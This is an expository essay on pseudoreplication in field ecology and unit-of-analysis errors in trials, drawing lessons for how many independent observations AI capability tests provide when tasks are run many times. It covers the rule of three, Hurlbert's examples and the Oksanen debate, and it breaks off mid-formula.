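# Pseudoreplication in ecology and cluster-randomized trials: lessons for testing what AI models can do

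## Units, replicates and what a capability test is asked to show

Pseudoreplication is the error of using variation among measurements to support a claim that requires variation among independent units. Ecologists named it when studying field experiments, where a researcher might take fifty soil samples from one burnt plot and fifty from one unburnt plot, then treat them as a hundred independent tests of the effect of fire. Medical statisticians use the term "unit-of-analysis error" for a closely related mistake, in which a trial assigns whole clinics or villages to a treatment but counts each patient as an independent unit. The same problem arises in testing AI models. A developer who wants to know whether a model can break into a computer network gives it a small number of tasks and runs it many times on each. Repeating a task is much easier than creating a new one, so most of the data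 come from repeated runs, and someone has to decide how much evidence those runs provide.

### Counting independent observations

A replicate is a repetition of an experiment in which the influences that the experimenter does not control can vary again. A farmer who tries a fertilizer on one field and gets a good harvest cannot separate the effect of the fertilizer from that of the field's drainage. If a second fertilized field, with different drainage, also does well, the fertilizer becomes the more likely explanation. Weighing the first field's grain again does not help to separate the two effects. Two observations are independent when someone who already knows the overall average cannot use one to better predict the other. Two weighings of the same grain are far from independent, because the first closely predicts the second.

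The usual formulas for a standard error assume that observations are independent. The standard error of an average is roughly the typical distance between a study's average and the true average if the whole study were repeated many times. For n independent observations with standard deviation s, it equals s/√n. If each observation is a success or a failure, with success rate p, this becomes √(p(1 − p)/n). Miller (2024), in *Adding Error Bars to Evals*, a guide to these calculations for people who test language models, recommends printing the standard error beneath every score and calculates a 95% confidence interval as the score plus or minus 1.96 standard errors. The √n appears because the variance of a sum of independent quantities is the sum of their variances. When observations resemble one another, the variance of the sum also includes a positive covariance term for every pair that is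 alike. The formula s/√n omits those terms, so it gives a standard error that is too small, and nothing in the output shows the mistake.

A standard error that is too small produces false alarms, or type I errors, in which a researcher concludes that a treatment works, or that two groups differ, when chance alone made the difference. By convention, researchers accept such errors 5% of the time and declare a difference when it exceeds 1.96 standard errors. *Pseudoreplication*, a chapter of the online guide Statistics Done Wrong, gives an example in which two groups of 100 patients take different blood-pressure drugs. After a month, the researcher measures every patient daily for ten days, collecting 1,000 readings per group. A patient with inherited low blood pressure therefore enters the group's average ten times.

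In the extreme case, a patient's ten readings are all the same, and the 1,000 readings hold no more information than 100. The true standard error is then √10, or about 3.2, times the one the researcher computed. A difference of 1.96 computed standard errors is only 0.62 true ones, so chance alone would make two drugs with identical effects look different in about 54% of such trials. Real readings vary from day to day, so the actual rate would lie between 5% and 54%, but the researcher cannot tell where without checking how similar each patient's readings are. The guide also gives the example of laboratory scientists who test hundreds of neurons from two rats and run the same risk.

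### Tasks, attempts and two opposite claims

In a capability test, the tester assembles a suite of tasks, runs the model on each task one or more times, and has a grader (a program, a person or another model) mark each attempt as a success or a failure. Milletarì and Kundu (2026), in *A Hierarchical Statistical Framework for Evaluating Agent Reliability*, formalize this structure for AI agents, which are models that act through software tools. They hold the model, the program that runs it and its environment fixed, so each task i has a success probability pᵢ for that model. If the model succeeds in Cᵢ of N attempts at the task, the tester estimates pᵢ as Cᵢ/N. Another attempt adds an outcome but does not change pᵢ.

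A language model usually picks its words partly at random, so two attempts at the same task can have different results. Scores usually vary more between tasks than between attempts at one task. *Science Prediction Universe* (2026) reports five runs of one model configuration, Astra Max, on each of 29 scientific tasks. The standard deviation of the scores was 0.150 within tasks, while that of the tasks' average scores was 0.219.

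When a tester wants to show that a model can do something, a single success is strong evidence, provided that the grader made no mistake. In *What AI Red-Team Evaluations Can and Cannot Prove*, Kaur (2026) calculates that if the procedure yields a false success with probability ε, a reproduced success multiplies the odds that the model is capable by 1/ε, or by 100 when ε is 0.01.

The opposite claim, that the model cannot do the thing, is an inability claim, and the test results that support it are failures. Developers can use such a claim in a safety case, a structured argument from evidence that a system's risk is acceptable. *Safety cases for frontier AI* (2024) sketches a safety case in which the developer argues that the system could not cause serious harm even if it tried. *Safety case template for frontier AI* (2024), from the Centre for the Governance of AI and the UK AI Safety Institute,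 develops this argument for cyber attacks. The developer lists the ways harm might occur, derives from them proxy tasks that a model can attempt in a test, sets the test conditions and connects the results back to the main claim.

The strength of the evidence from a run of failures depends heavily on the success rate that the tester is trying to rule out. Kaur takes the case of 520 harmful requests that draw no harmful answer. This result shifts the odds between a true rate of 1% and one of 0.5% nearly fourteenfold towards the lower rate. Between 0.1% and 0.05%, the shift is a factor of only 1.3, which is almost no evidence. Kaur also maintains that a null result hardly changes the odds between a capable and an incapable model, however many trials there are, but that seems too strong. A model with a 1% success rate would fail all 520 attempts only about 0.5% of the time, so 520 failures would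 be good evidence against a rate that high. Kaur's point holds when the tester's prompts and tools give even a capable model almost no chance of success. Running more trials does not fix weak elicitation (the prompts, tools and effort used to bring out a model's best performance).

The claim may also concern more than one attempt. In *Clean Sheets and Checkpoints*, Yanambaka Venkata, McBride and colleagues (2026) ask what a record without successes (a "clean sheet") implies about a long campaign of attempts in real use. They consider a task with four milestones, where the model has failed all ten attempts at each milestone. Under their assumptions, if every failure in real use sends the model back to the beginning, these forty failures support the claim, at 97.5% confidence, that the model has at most a 1% chance of completing the task in up to 169 tries at single milestones. If the model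 keeps every milestone it has passed, the same failures support that claim for only 10 tries.

### The upper bound after no successes

Suppose a model attempts each of 10 tasks 100 times, and the grader records no successes. What success rate is still compatible with these 1,000 failures?

When the observed success rate is zero, the ordinary standard error is useless, because √(p(1 − p)/n) is zero for any n. Milletarì and Kundu warn that a standard error of zero does not establish that the probability of success is zero. Medicine has a better tool, which Eypasch (1995) explained in *Probability of adverse events that have not yet occurred* to surgeons who had begun to report series of keyhole operations with no deaths or serious injuries.

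Suppose that each attempt succeeds with probability p, independently of the others. One attempt fails with probability 1 − p, and n attempts all fail with probability (1 − p)ⁿ. The higher p is, the less likely a clean record becomes. The upper bound is the value of p at which a clean record would turn up just 5% of the time:

(1 − p)ⁿ = 0.05, and therefore p = 1 − 0.05^(1/n).

The natural logarithm of 0.05 is nearly −3, so 0.05^(1/n) is about e^(−3/n), which for large n is about 1 − 3/n. The bound is then roughly 3/n. This is the rule of three, which Eypasch takes from a 1983 paper by the statistician Hanley and recommends for n above 30. The rule is still fairly accurate at n = 20, where it gives 15% and the exact formula gives 14%.

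For n = 1,000 the exact bound is 0.299% and the shortcut gives 0.3%, or about one success in 333 attempts. Kaur applies the same formula to the 520 harmful requests and gets 0.57%.

Readers can easily find such a figure more reassuring than they should. The 95% describes the method, meaning that a model with any success rate above the bound would have had less than a 5% chance of failing every attempt. The result doesn't rule out rates below the bound, and a model that succeeds on average once in a thousand attempts would still fail all 1,000 about 37% of the time. This matters when someone can retry at will, because a model whose true success rate was exactly at the bound would, by construction, have a 95% chance of succeeding at least once in the next 1,000 attempts.

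A small series of operations cannot rule out a substantial risk of a complication, even if the complication never occurs in it. Eypasch and his colleagues collected published reports of appendix and gall-bladder operations, none of which recorded a major vascular injury that led to death or the loss of a limb. The upper bounds on the risk of such an injury still ranged from 4 in 1,000 in the largest series to 12 in 100 in the smallest. Eypasch therefore objected to surgeons who had declared a technique the method of choice based on one series.

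O'Reilly's *Case Summary*, from a business statistics textbook, lists the rule's conditions as independent events, two possible outcomes and a constant probability. A grader who marks only success or failure supplies the two outcomes, but the probability is unlikely to be constant across ten tasks of unequal difficulty. The events may not be independent either, because a hundred attempts in the capability test share a task. Even in the surgical series, where counting operations seems natural because each had its own patient, patients at one hospital share its surgeons and equipment.

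### A thousand observations or ten?

There is a reasonable argument for putting n = 1,000 into the formula. If the tester resets everything properly, the model keeps no memory of earlier attempts, and each attempt starts from the same state with fresh random choices. Milletarì and Kundu therefore model attempts as independent, given the task's success probability. Under this assumption, more attempts can make the estimate of average performance on these ten tasks as precise as the tester likes.

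The argument for n = 10 is that if the model fails a task because it does not know a required technique, the next 99 attempts will probably fail for the same reason, much as one patient's inherited blood pressure affects all ten readings. Using n = 10 raises the formula's upper bound from 0.3% to about 26%.

The disagreement is partly about what the tester wants to know. *New Report*, a February 2026 announcement from the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), distinguishes benchmark accuracy, or performance on the fixed questions of a test, from generalized accuracy, or performance across the wider population of similar questions. Each needs its own uncertainty calculation. If a test has ten questions, a tester who wants to measure generalized accuracy has a sample of ten, however many times the model attempted each question.

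Milletarì and Kundu show the size of the effect in a simulation of 20 tasks with 20 attempts at each. They drew each task's success probability at random between 0 and 1. Treating all 400 attempts as independent evidence about the population of tasks gave a standard error of 0.025, while grouping them by task gave 0.073, about 2.9 times as large. Both methods gave the same average success rate, 48%. When they raised the number of attempts per task to 100, the standard error from the pooled attempts shrank further, though the number of tasks had not changed.

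For average scores, several recent works advise against pooling repeated answers. Miller rejects a standard error computed across all repeated answers, because answers to the same question are not independent. *How Much Can Repeated Running Buy?* (2026), a study of coding tests, recommends computing intervals by resampling whole problems. *Evaluating Local Language Model Agents for Data Engineering* (2026), a study with fifteen tasks and five attempts per task in each condition, uses the task as its unit of analysis and presents its intervals as describing that task set.

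These calculations use variation in scores to estimate how much attempts on one task resemble one another. The record of 10 tasks and 100 attempts has no variation, so it doesn't establish that n is 10. Ten tasks that the model can never solve would produce this record, and ten tasks that it solves once in 10,000 attempts usually would too. The tester has to get the degree of resemblance from another source. Attempts and tasks may not be the only possible units, either. Kaur points out that an expert who sends a model a hundred probes, adapting each to the last reply, has run one trial.

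Ecologists and medical trialists faced the same kind of question because they too could add measurements much more easily than independent units. An ecologist studying how warming affects ponds may have the money to heat only two, but can fill sample bottles from them all summer. A trialist studying a broadcast health campaign cannot reach one villager without reaching the neighbours, so the trial must assign whole villages, and a dozen villages may include thousands of participants. Researchers in both fields had to decide which count to use as the sample size when calculating the standard error, and the choice depended on the wording of the conclusion as much as on the data. Five hundred bottles can describe two heated ponds very well, but for a conclusion about how warming affects ponds in general, the sample includes only two heated ponds.

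## Pseudoreplication in field ecology

*Pseudoreplication and the Design of Ecological Field Experiments* (Hurlbert, 1984) gave ecologists the term "pseudoreplication" for the error. Hurlbert, a biologist at San Diego State University, had noticed it in the early 1970s while reviewing research on pesticides in lakes and ponds. Hurlbert (1993) recalled in *Dragging Statistical Malpractice into the Sunshine* that one referee saw nothing new in the manuscript and suggested cutting its 90 pages to a letter. The principle itself was old. The paper opens with a 1930 remark by the statisticians R. A. Fisher and J. Wishart, who considered it already unthinkable to judge a treatment from one treated and one untreated plot. Ecologists were still doing so fifty years later, and the paper listed them by name, including Hurlbert for a 1971 study.

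### Leaf bags on a lake bed

The central example is a study of how fast maple leaves decompose on a lake bed where the water is one metre deep. A researcher fills eight small nylon-net bags with leaves, sets them down together at one spot on the one-metre depth line, and collects them a month later to measure how much organic matter each has lost. The average loss describes that spot well, but it is a poor basis for a claim about the whole depth line because bags lying side by side don't show how much the rate varies from spot to spot.

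Now the researcher wants to compare the one-metre line with the ten-metre line, but puts all eight bags for each line at a single spot. A t test, which compares the difference between two averages with the scatter within each group, gives a significant result. Hurlbert accepts the test, but only as evidence that the two spots differ. Two spots at the same depth might have differed just as much, so treating the result as evidence of a difference between depths is pseudoreplication.

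Hurlbert defines pseudoreplication as "testing for treatment effects with an error term inappropriate to the hypothesis being considered". The error term is the chance variation against which a researcher judges a difference. The variation among bags at each spot is the right error term for comparing two spots. Comparing two depths requires the variation among spots at the same depth, which a researcher can't estimate from eight bags piled at one spot.

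The paper deliberately leaves out mathematics, but a little arithmetic shows how large the effect can be. Suppose that the decomposition rate varies as much from spot to spot along a depth line as it does from bag to bag within a spot, with variance v in both cases. If we estimate the line's average rate from eight bags at one spot, the estimate has variance v + v/8, because all eight bags share their spot's deviation from the line's average. The t test uses only v/8. The true variance is nine times that, so the true standard error is three times the computed one, and two depths with identical average rates would appear to differ nearly half the time. Adding more bags at the same spot makes such false differences more common, because it shrinks the v/8 term without reducing v.

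Spreading the same eight bags along the line reduces the variance of their average from the original 1.13v. The variance falls to v/2 + v/8, or about 0.63v, with two groups of four, to 0.38v with four pairs, and to 0.25v with every bag at its own randomly chosen spot. Hurlbert mentions all three arrangements as possible. A researcher who groups the bags must average each group and analyse the averages, because the locations are the experimental units and the bags are only measuring instruments.

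Hurlbert finds that researchers in studies of this kind often sample a smaller area than the "inference space implicit in the hypothesis being tested". The inference space depends on what the researcher wants to claim. In a variation on the leaf-bag experiment, eight bags of oak leaves and eight of maple are scattered at random within one plot on the one-metre line. This allows a valid comparison of the two species at that location, which is enough if the researcher cares only about that plot. To compare the species along the one-metre line, the researcher has to disperse both sets of bags over two or more randomly selected points on it. A claim about a whole class of lakes requires bags in all of those lakes or in a random sample of them.

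### Measurement and manipulation

Hurlbert calls the comparison of depths a mensurative experiment, which means that the researcher only takes measurements at one or more points in space or time. In a manipulative experiment there are at least two treatments, different units receive different ones, and the researcher can decide at random which unit gets which. Measuring photosynthesis in oaks and maples that already grow in a forest is mensurative, because nobody can assign a species to a location. Setting out bags of oak and maple leaves is manipulative, even though the work in the field looks almost the same. (A capability test in which one model attempts a fixed suite of tasks is closer to the mensurative kind.)

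Mensurative and manipulative experiments need different precautions. In a mensurative experiment, the things being compared are usually already separate, as the two depth lines are, and the researcher's main job is to disperse the samples properly within each. In a manipulative experiment, the researcher must also mix the treatments among one another in space and time, which Hurlbert calls interspersion. If the eight maple bags go into one half-square-metre plot and the eight oak bags into the plot next to it, the experiment can show only that maple leaves in the first plot decay at a different rate from oak leaves in the second. The plots almost certainly differ, even if they look identical, and something may happen to just one of them during the month.

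Hurlbert calls such accidents "nondemonic intrusion", meaning chance events that affect an experiment while it is running. In the paper's best illustration, eight aquaria of plankton sit on a laboratory bench. The researcher adds the insecticide DDT to the four on the left and keeps the four on the right as controls. Someone then leaves an open bottle of formaldehyde at the control end for an afternoon, and the researcher wrongly concludes that DDT stimulates photosynthesis. This could happen even if the aquaria were extremely similar at the start. If the researcher had alternated the treatments along the bench, the fumes would have reached some aquaria in each group. They would mostly have increased the scatter within both groups, making a real effect harder to detect but a false one unlikely.

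Random assignment usually intersperses treatments, but not reliably when there are few units. If two treatments have four units each, arranged in a row, chance puts all of one treatment at one end in 2 of the 70 possible layouts, or about 3% of the time. With three units each, this happens 10% of the time. Hurlbert would reject such a layout and draw again. Fisher, who introduced randomization into experiments, objected to this kind of redrawing because the researcher then no longer knows the exact probability of a false positive. Hurlbert replies that the 5% in a significance test is an average over all possible layouts, whereas the researcher uses only one. If the ground varies steadily from one end to the other, a segregated layout has a false-positive rate above 5%, and a well-mixed one usually has a lower rate. Hurlbert's reply seems good for someone planning a single small experiment,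 because an error rate averaged over unused layouts is of little use to them.

### One unit per treatment

In simple pseudoreplication, the most common form in the paper, each treatment has only one experimental unit. The researcher takes many samples from each unit and analyses them as if they came from separate units. Hurlbert illustrates the consequences with an invented field of beetles and a herbicide that has no effect on them.

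In Design A, the researcher divides the field into two halves that look alike but average 52 and 50 beetles per square metre. The variance among one-square-metre samples is 64 in each half. The researcher samples both halves, finds no significant difference, sprays one half and samples both again after 48 hours. In Design B, the researcher divides the field into a grid of four-by-four-metre plots, picks some at random for spraying and an equal number as controls, and counts the beetles on one square metre of each. Because the herbicide does nothing, any significant difference is a false positive. The table gives the false-positive rates that Hurlbert calculated for a test at the 5% level.

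| Samples per half (A) or plots per treatment (B) | Design A: two halves | Design B: random plots |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 3 | .06 | .05 |
| 10 | .09 | .05 |
| 30 | .16 | .05 |
| 100 | .42 | .05 |
| 300 | .88 | .05 |

Under design A, a researcher who takes 300 samples from each half is misled far more often than one who takes three. With n samples from each half, the standard error of the difference is √(2 × 64/n). At n = 30 this is 2.07, slightly more than the true difference of 2 beetles, so the test usually misses it. At n = 300 the standard error is 0.65, about a third of the true difference, so the test usually detects it. The test is working properly, because the halves do differ, but the researcher is wrong to attribute the difference to the herbicide. As n grows, the rate of false positives for a herbicide effect approaches 1.

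Under design B, more plots also reduce the standard error. But random selection spreads the richer and poorer plots across both groups, so the chance difference between the group averages tends to shrink at the same rate. The false-positive rate therefore stays at 5%.

The same figures apply before spraying, when the researcher checks whether the two halves are alike. In several of the studies that Hurlbert criticizes, researchers found no significant difference between the treated and control units beforehand, and took this as grounds for attributing any later difference to the treatment. But two areas of land differ in practically every measurable property, so a non-significant result mainly reflects how few samples the researcher took. Hurlbert distinguishes true replication from pseudoreplication by how the chance of finding a significant difference before treatment changes as samples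 are added. When the researcher has assigned the units at random, that chance is 5% however many units and samples there are, but with one unit per treatment it rises with every added sample.

Some researchers argued that replication was unnecessary because their units were nearly identical. The Controlled Ecosystem Pollution Experiment added pollutants to plastic enclosures hung in the sea, some holding 1,700 cubic metres of water. Its staff had watched four untreated enclosures for 30 days and judged them similar enough to use only one per treatment in most experiments. Hurlbert checked the similarity using their own graphs. On day 15, the amount of phytoplankton in the four untreated enclosures ranged from 457 to 2,290, a fivefold difference. If there had been only two enclosures, and one had contained copper, a difference that large could easily have been mistaken for an effect of copper.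 Even if the enclosures had been as alike as the staff implied, that would have justified reducing replication to two enclosures per treatment, but not eliminating it.

Fisher once made this mistake. In 1923 he analysed a potato experiment with twelve varieties, three potassium treatments, and plots with and without farmyard manure. Other people had laid it out, with all the manure on one half of the land. Fisher tested for an effect of manure anyway and found none. In his 1925 textbook, he analysed only the manured half and did not mention the other.

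Hurlbert does not object to experiments with a single unit per treatment. Lakes and rivers are hard to replicate, and when the researcher expects a very large effect or needs only a rough estimate, one unit may be the best choice. He praises the deforestation experiment at Hubbard Brook and the fertilization of whole lakes in Canada, where researchers demonstrated their effects convincingly with hardly any inferential statistics. He defines pseudoreplication as a combination of a design and an analysis, so the researcher can avoid it by adding units, dropping the significance test, or claiming less.

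Ecologists already disagreed about how far statistics can help when there is only one treated site. In a 1979 book, R. H. Green recommended a design for studying the discharge of waste into a river. The researcher samples upstream and downstream, before and after the discharge begins, and tests whether the difference between the two places has changed. This is better than a single comparison afterwards because it allows for differences that already existed. Hurlbert rejects the test because it assumes that the difference between the two stretches would have stayed constant without the waste, when the difference between any two stretches of river changes all the time. He would present the data in graphs and tables instead. Other ecologists have since objected to parts of the concept of pseudoreplication, among them Oksanen, whom Hurlbert accused in reply of overvaluing the statistical treatment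 of unreplicated experiments.

### Repeated dates, error bars and shared equipment

Temporal pseudoreplication differs from the simple form only in that the researcher takes the samples one after another. Someone with one treated pond and one control pond might sample both on ten dates and count the dates as ten replicates of each treatment. But an algal bloom that appears in one pond in the third week will probably still be there in the fourth, so successive samples resemble one another and the risk of a false positive is very high. Repeated visits are useful for purposes such as following how a response develops, but they don't increase the number of ponds.

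The implicit form involves no significance test. The researcher samples one unit per treatment, reports the averages with standard errors or 95% confidence intervals, and discusses the effect of the treatment as though non-overlapping intervals had proved it. This is the least clear-cut form because, for Hurlbert, whether the label fits depends on how aware of the problem the researcher seems to be. He suggests reporting standard deviations instead. A standard error shrinks as samples are added, which looks like growing certainty about the treatment, while a standard deviation describes how variable the samples are and does not shrink in this way.

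Units that look separate may also share equipment whose failure affects them all. Hurlbert describes two sets of four aquaria, one set per treatment, that alternate along the bench. The layout is sound, but each set shares one heating, aeration or filtration system, so a pump failure would affect every aquarium in one treatment and none in the other. The design guards against such failures no better than putting each set in its own room. The researcher can either give every aquarium its own system, so that a failure affects only one unit, or connect all eight to the same system, so that it affects both treatments alike.

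Many laboratory studies of temperature have this weakness, because constant-temperature rooms are expensive and most laboratories have few. A room at 10°C and another at 25°C will usually also differ in lighting and in the chemicals in the air, and a spill in one room reaches every animal at that temperature. Counting the animals, or even the tanks, as replicates therefore overstates the evidence about temperature. Units that are far apart may not be independent either, so the researcher has to ask what single event could affect all the units of one treatment at once.

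### Pooling the voles

In the forms above, the researcher usually lacks replicates. In sacrificial pseudoreplication the researcher has them and throws the information away. The example in the paper concerns the sex ratio of voles and whether predation by foxes changes it. The researcher marks out four one-hectare plots in a large field, puts fox-proof fences around two of them, leaves the other two open, and traps voles a month later. Call one pair of plots A and the other B. Hurlbert supplies these invented catches:

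| Plot | Males | Females | Males as % of catch |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| A1 | 22 | 13 | 63 |
| A2 | 9 | 7 | 56 |
| B1 | 15 | 10 | 60 |
| B2 | 97 | 130 | 43 |

The procedure he criticizes, which he found in published work on small mammals, has two steps. The researcher first uses a chi-square test, which compares counts with those expected if the groups did not differ, to see whether the two plots in each pair have different sex ratios. The chi-square values are 0.019 for the A plots and 2.06 for the B plots, both below the 3.84 needed for significance at the 5% level. The researcher therefore adds together the plots in each pair, getting 31 males and 20 females for A (61% male) and 112 males and 140 females for B (44% male). A chi-square test on these totals, with Yates's correction for small samples, gives 3.91, which puts the P value just below .05, and the researcher concludes that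 foxes affect the sex ratio of voles.

The result is very different when the plots are treated as the units. The average percentage of males is 59.6 in the A plots and 51.4 in the B plots, a difference of 8.2 percentage points. The standard error of this difference, calculated from the four plot percentages, is 9.2 points. This gives a t statistic of 0.89 with two degrees of freedom and a P value of about .47. If foxes had no effect, nearly half of such experiments would still show a difference at least this large.

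Plot B2 accounts for the discrepancy. It supplied 227 of the 303 voles and 90% of those in the B pair, so the pooled figure of 44% mostly reflects that plot's sex ratio. The other B plot, at 60%, lies between the two A plots. Something about B2 may have favoured females, or its females may have been easier to trap, but nothing in the data connects its sex ratio with foxes.

Hurlbert makes four objections to the pooling. First, voles from one plot are independent observations of that plot's sex ratio, but the pooled voles are two sets of related observations. Second, pooling discards the variation between plots, which is the only available measure of how much plots differ for reasons other than foxes. Third, the pooled test treats each vole as an experimental unit, although the researcher fenced whole plots. Fourth, pooling gives B2 nine times the weight of B1. The larger catch makes the estimate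 of B2's sex ratio more precise, but it is no reason to think B2 more typical of its treatment.

The preliminary test does not justify the pooling either. Any two plots differ. Like the check on the two halves of the beetle field, the test shows only whether the researcher can detect the difference. With only 25 voles in B1, even the gap between 60% and 43% was not significant.

Hurlbert recommends either a t test on the plot values or a U test, which uses only their rank order, and concedes that with two plots per treatment these "do not have much power". In fact, the U test can't give a significant result here, because four plots can be split into two pairs by rank in only six ways, and two of these are the most extreme, so P can never be lower than 2/6, or .33. The t test could detect an effect, but with this much variation the difference would have to be about 40 percentage points. The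 experiment was too small to answer its question, and pooling 303 voles hid this. Every published case of this form that Hurlbert cites had only two replicates per treatment. This may not be a coincidence, since valid tests would have produced few significant results or none.

### One recording for a whole dialect

In these examples the researcher has too few plots, ponds or locations. A researcher can also have too few of the materials presented to the subjects. Kroodsma discussed this problem in *Design of Song Playback Experiments* (1986), which concerns experiments where researchers play recorded song to wild birds and watch how they respond. He combined the designs of several recent publications into an imaginary experiment and then criticized it.

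The birds are blue-winged warblers, whose males each have two types of song. The first type varies little across the species' range, while the second varies from place to place. The researcher wants to know whether males distinguish local from foreign versions of the second type but not of the first. The researcher records one example of each type in Amherst, Massachusetts, and in Millbrook, New York. For each type, two loudspeakers 20 metres apart then play the Amherst and Millbrook versions alternately to males in Amherst. To find out which speaker the bird stays closer to, the researcher estimates the bird's position and calls it out to an assistant. In twenty playbacks to ten males, the birds show a significant preference between the two versions of the second type (P = .05) but not of the first (P = .50). The researcher concludes that the birds recognize dialects in only one type of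 song.

Twenty playbacks to ten birds give a sample size of ten. Treating the playbacks as twenty independent samples is the same mistake as treating repeated blood-pressure readings as independent, and the researcher can correct it by testing more birds.

Testing more birds would not make up for having too few recordings. The conclusion is about local and foreign songs in general, but the birds have heard only one recording of each. The Millbrook recording may have more background noise or a longer song, and the males may be responding to that. Familiarity could also affect their responses, since one of the ten males hears his own song and several hear a neighbour's. Testing a thousand warblers could establish beyond reasonable doubt that warblers respond differently to these two recordings, but it would not show whether they respond differently to local and foreign dialects. The recordings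 are a sample, just as the birds are, and there is only one recording per category, much as a capability test may use one task to represent a whole skill.

Ideally, Kroodsma would make a new tape for every playback, or 20 tapes for each type of song. At the least, he would use several, perhaps four or five for 20 playbacks, so that one unusual song cannot dominate the result. If the researcher randomly selects the recordings within each place, accidental features such as noise and length tend to cancel out, as soil differences do among randomly chosen plots.

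Even then the experiment would compare only two places. Amherst songs might provoke males of the species more strongly wherever they live. Kroodsma would prefer a different dialect for each playback but admits that visiting so many areas is impractical. At a minimum, he wants the researcher to repeat the experiment in Millbrook. If the males there respond more strongly to Millbrook songs, it becomes hard to maintain that Amherst songs are simply more provocative. If they also respond more strongly to Amherst songs, that would count against the dialect explanation. The check is easy and can rule out an important alternative, although two places are still a very small sample of the species' range.

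Replication would not fix every flaw in the imaginary experiment. The researcher played the second type of song in May and the first type afterwards, so the males may have lost interest as the season went on or become used to the loudspeakers. The researcher also kept adding playbacks until the result became significant, which raises the false-positive rate even when every observation is independent. The experiment is deliberately bad, but its parts came from published work.

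### How common the error was

Hurlbert examined 156 papers on manipulative field experiments, most of them from the late 1970s, to find out how often ecologists pseudoreplicated. Some papers reported several experiments of different designs, so he counted 176 studies. Of these, 48 (27%) involved pseudoreplication. But 75 of the 176 studies used no inferential statistics, so they could not contain the error as he defined it. Of the 101 that did use them, 48% involved pseudoreplication. The last column below uses this smaller denominator.

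| Subject | Studies | With pseudoreplication | Share of all studies | Share of those using inferential statistics |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Freshwater plankton | 48 | 5 | 10% | 26% |
| Marine benthos (sea-floor life) | 57 | 18 | 32% | 62% |
| Small mammals | 24 | 12 | 50% | 57% |
| Other topics | 47 | 13 | 28% | 41% |
| All | 176 | 48 | 27% | 48% |

Hurlbert links the differences in pseudoreplication rates to the difficulty of the fieldwork. Plankton experiments are the easiest to replicate and had the lowest rate. Small-mammal experiments need large plots and much trapping, and half of all such studies contained the error. This fits the idea that ecologists pseudoreplicate when samples are easy to collect but experimental units are hard to add. Difficulty doesn't explain everything, because marine benthos studies, which Hurlbert ranks between the other two in difficulty, had the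 highest rate among studies that used statistics.

The sample was not random. It consisted of recent issues of selected journals, one edited volume, the bibliographies of several reviews and a couple of papers he had happened to come across. He left out papers that described their design and analysis too vaguely to classify, and their authors may have done better or worse than the rest. He made all the judgments himself, and he had a strong view of the matter. But he named the studies he faulted, so anyone could check them.

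A second survey provides a partial check. Eleven graduate students in a course on experimental design each looked for about 50 reports of manipulative experiments on a topic of their choice. They found pseudoreplication in 62 of 537 reports (12%), but many of the 537 used no inferential statistics. Eight of the students also counted the reports that described the design adequately and used such statistics. Of these 191 reports, 50 (26%) contained the error. The rate varied by topic, from 1 of 34 reports on the effects of ionizing radiation to 7 of 11 on the relationship between plants and temperature.

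The students' rate of 26% is little more than half of Hurlbert's 48%. He suggests that this is partly because they included laboratory studies and partly because they had more trouble than he did with unclear descriptions. Both explanations are plausible, but he tested neither, and less experienced readers could also find pseudoreplication in a sound study. The true rate in ecology at the time is therefore uncertain. Even a rate of 26% would mean that about one in four of the analyses where pseudoreplication was possible contained it.

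The American Statistical Association gave the paper its Snedecor Award for the best paper in biometry in 1984, and both biologists and statisticians adopted the term "pseudoreplication". Hurlbert had expected that editors could greatly improve the statistical analyses in published reports within a year or two, but in 1993 he still saw no sign of improvement.

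## The dispute over pseudoreplication among ecologists

Hurlbert's paper changed what referees looked for, and some ecologists thought it also kept sound work out of the journals. One was Lauri Oksanen, who studied voles, lemmings and the plants they graze on northern tundra. In *Logic of experiments in ecology*, Oksanen (2001) called the concept of pseudoreplication an "entirely unwarranted stigmatization" of a reasonable way to study large natural systems. The argument that followed lasted more than a decade and spread to researchers in animal behaviour. Much of it was bad-tempered, but the two sides ended up closer than the titles of their papers suggest.

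### Large systems and small plots

Oksanen objected mainly that ecologists were shrinking their experiments to replicate them. His own work shows why this can be a mistake. He wanted to test the hypothesis that predators hold down plant-eating mammals only where the land is productive enough. On poorer land, the grazers should multiply until food runs short, with drastic effects on the vegetation. Testing this requires one experiment on each side of the productivity threshold, and each must cover a large area, because in a fine mosaic of rich and poor patches, predators that live off the rich patches also hunt in the poor ones, which can hide the predicted contrast. Ten pairs of small patches would give a precise estimate of the difference between such patches but would not test the hypothesis.

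Short experiments can fail in the same way. Oksanen discusses an enclosure study in which researchers gave voles extra food and reduced predation. Both measures helped the voles, but this did little to show whether predators or food determine the number of voles in the long run, because either measure could raise it temporarily whichever one does.

A referee once suggested that Oksanen's group repeat its pairs of experiments on the slopes of several mountains. Oksanen regarded this as a way to cheat, because the sites would look well dispersed on a map, but the unproductive ones would still all be higher up than the productive ones, and many things besides productivity change with altitude.

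Oksanen's alternative is to obtain the replicates afterwards. Researchers run similar unreplicated experiments in different areas, and someone combines the results in a meta-analysis, a statistical summary of separate studies. He wants funders to consider this approach before paying for a few large replicated experiments, because the same money would cover more places.

In his 2004 reply, *On misinterpretations of pseudoreplication and related matters*, Hurlbert had little faith in this plan. With one unit per treatment, each study's estimate contains a lot of random error, so he expected the combined estimate to be noisy too. He knew of no meta-analysis in ecology that had produced a significant new insight. He added that a team running an expensive experiment can measure many extra variables cheaply, but can draw few firm conclusions about them without replicates.

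A simple calculation supports Oksanen on noise. Suppose there is money for eight ponds, four treated and four untreated. Let v be the variance between ponds and w the variance of the treatment's true effect between regions. If all eight ponds are in one region, the estimated average effect has variance w + v/2. With one pair in each of four regions, it has variance w/4 + v/2. The variance due to ponds is the same in both designs, but the variance due to regions falls to a quarter. Taken together, the four pairs are a replicated experiment whose units are regions. The weakness of this plan is practical, because all four studies have to take place, use comparable methods and be published whatever they find. Until then, each researcher has only one unreplicated pair of ponds.

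### What holds for all must hold for any

Oksanen also argued on philosophical grounds that replication is often unnecessary, even when researchers can afford it. He followed the philosopher Karl Popper, who held that scientists cannot reliably infer causes from data and must instead propose a hypothesis, deduce predictions from it and see whether these fail. Such a prediction is an "all-statement", which covers every system in a defined category. If the prediction is that any rocky shore in the Pacific Northwest will change drastically once a certain predator is gone, it applies to whichever shore the researcher picks. Oksanen concluded that two systems, one of them randomly assigned to the treatment, are normally enough.

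The argument comes with a condition, which is that the predicted change must be far larger than the background variation. Oksanen puts this in terms of probabilities. Let e be the probability that sampling and measurement error would produce the observed difference, and l the probability that some local factor other than the treatment would. The probability of seeing the difference without any treatment effect is then

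p₀ = 1 − (1 − e)(1 − l) = e + l − el.

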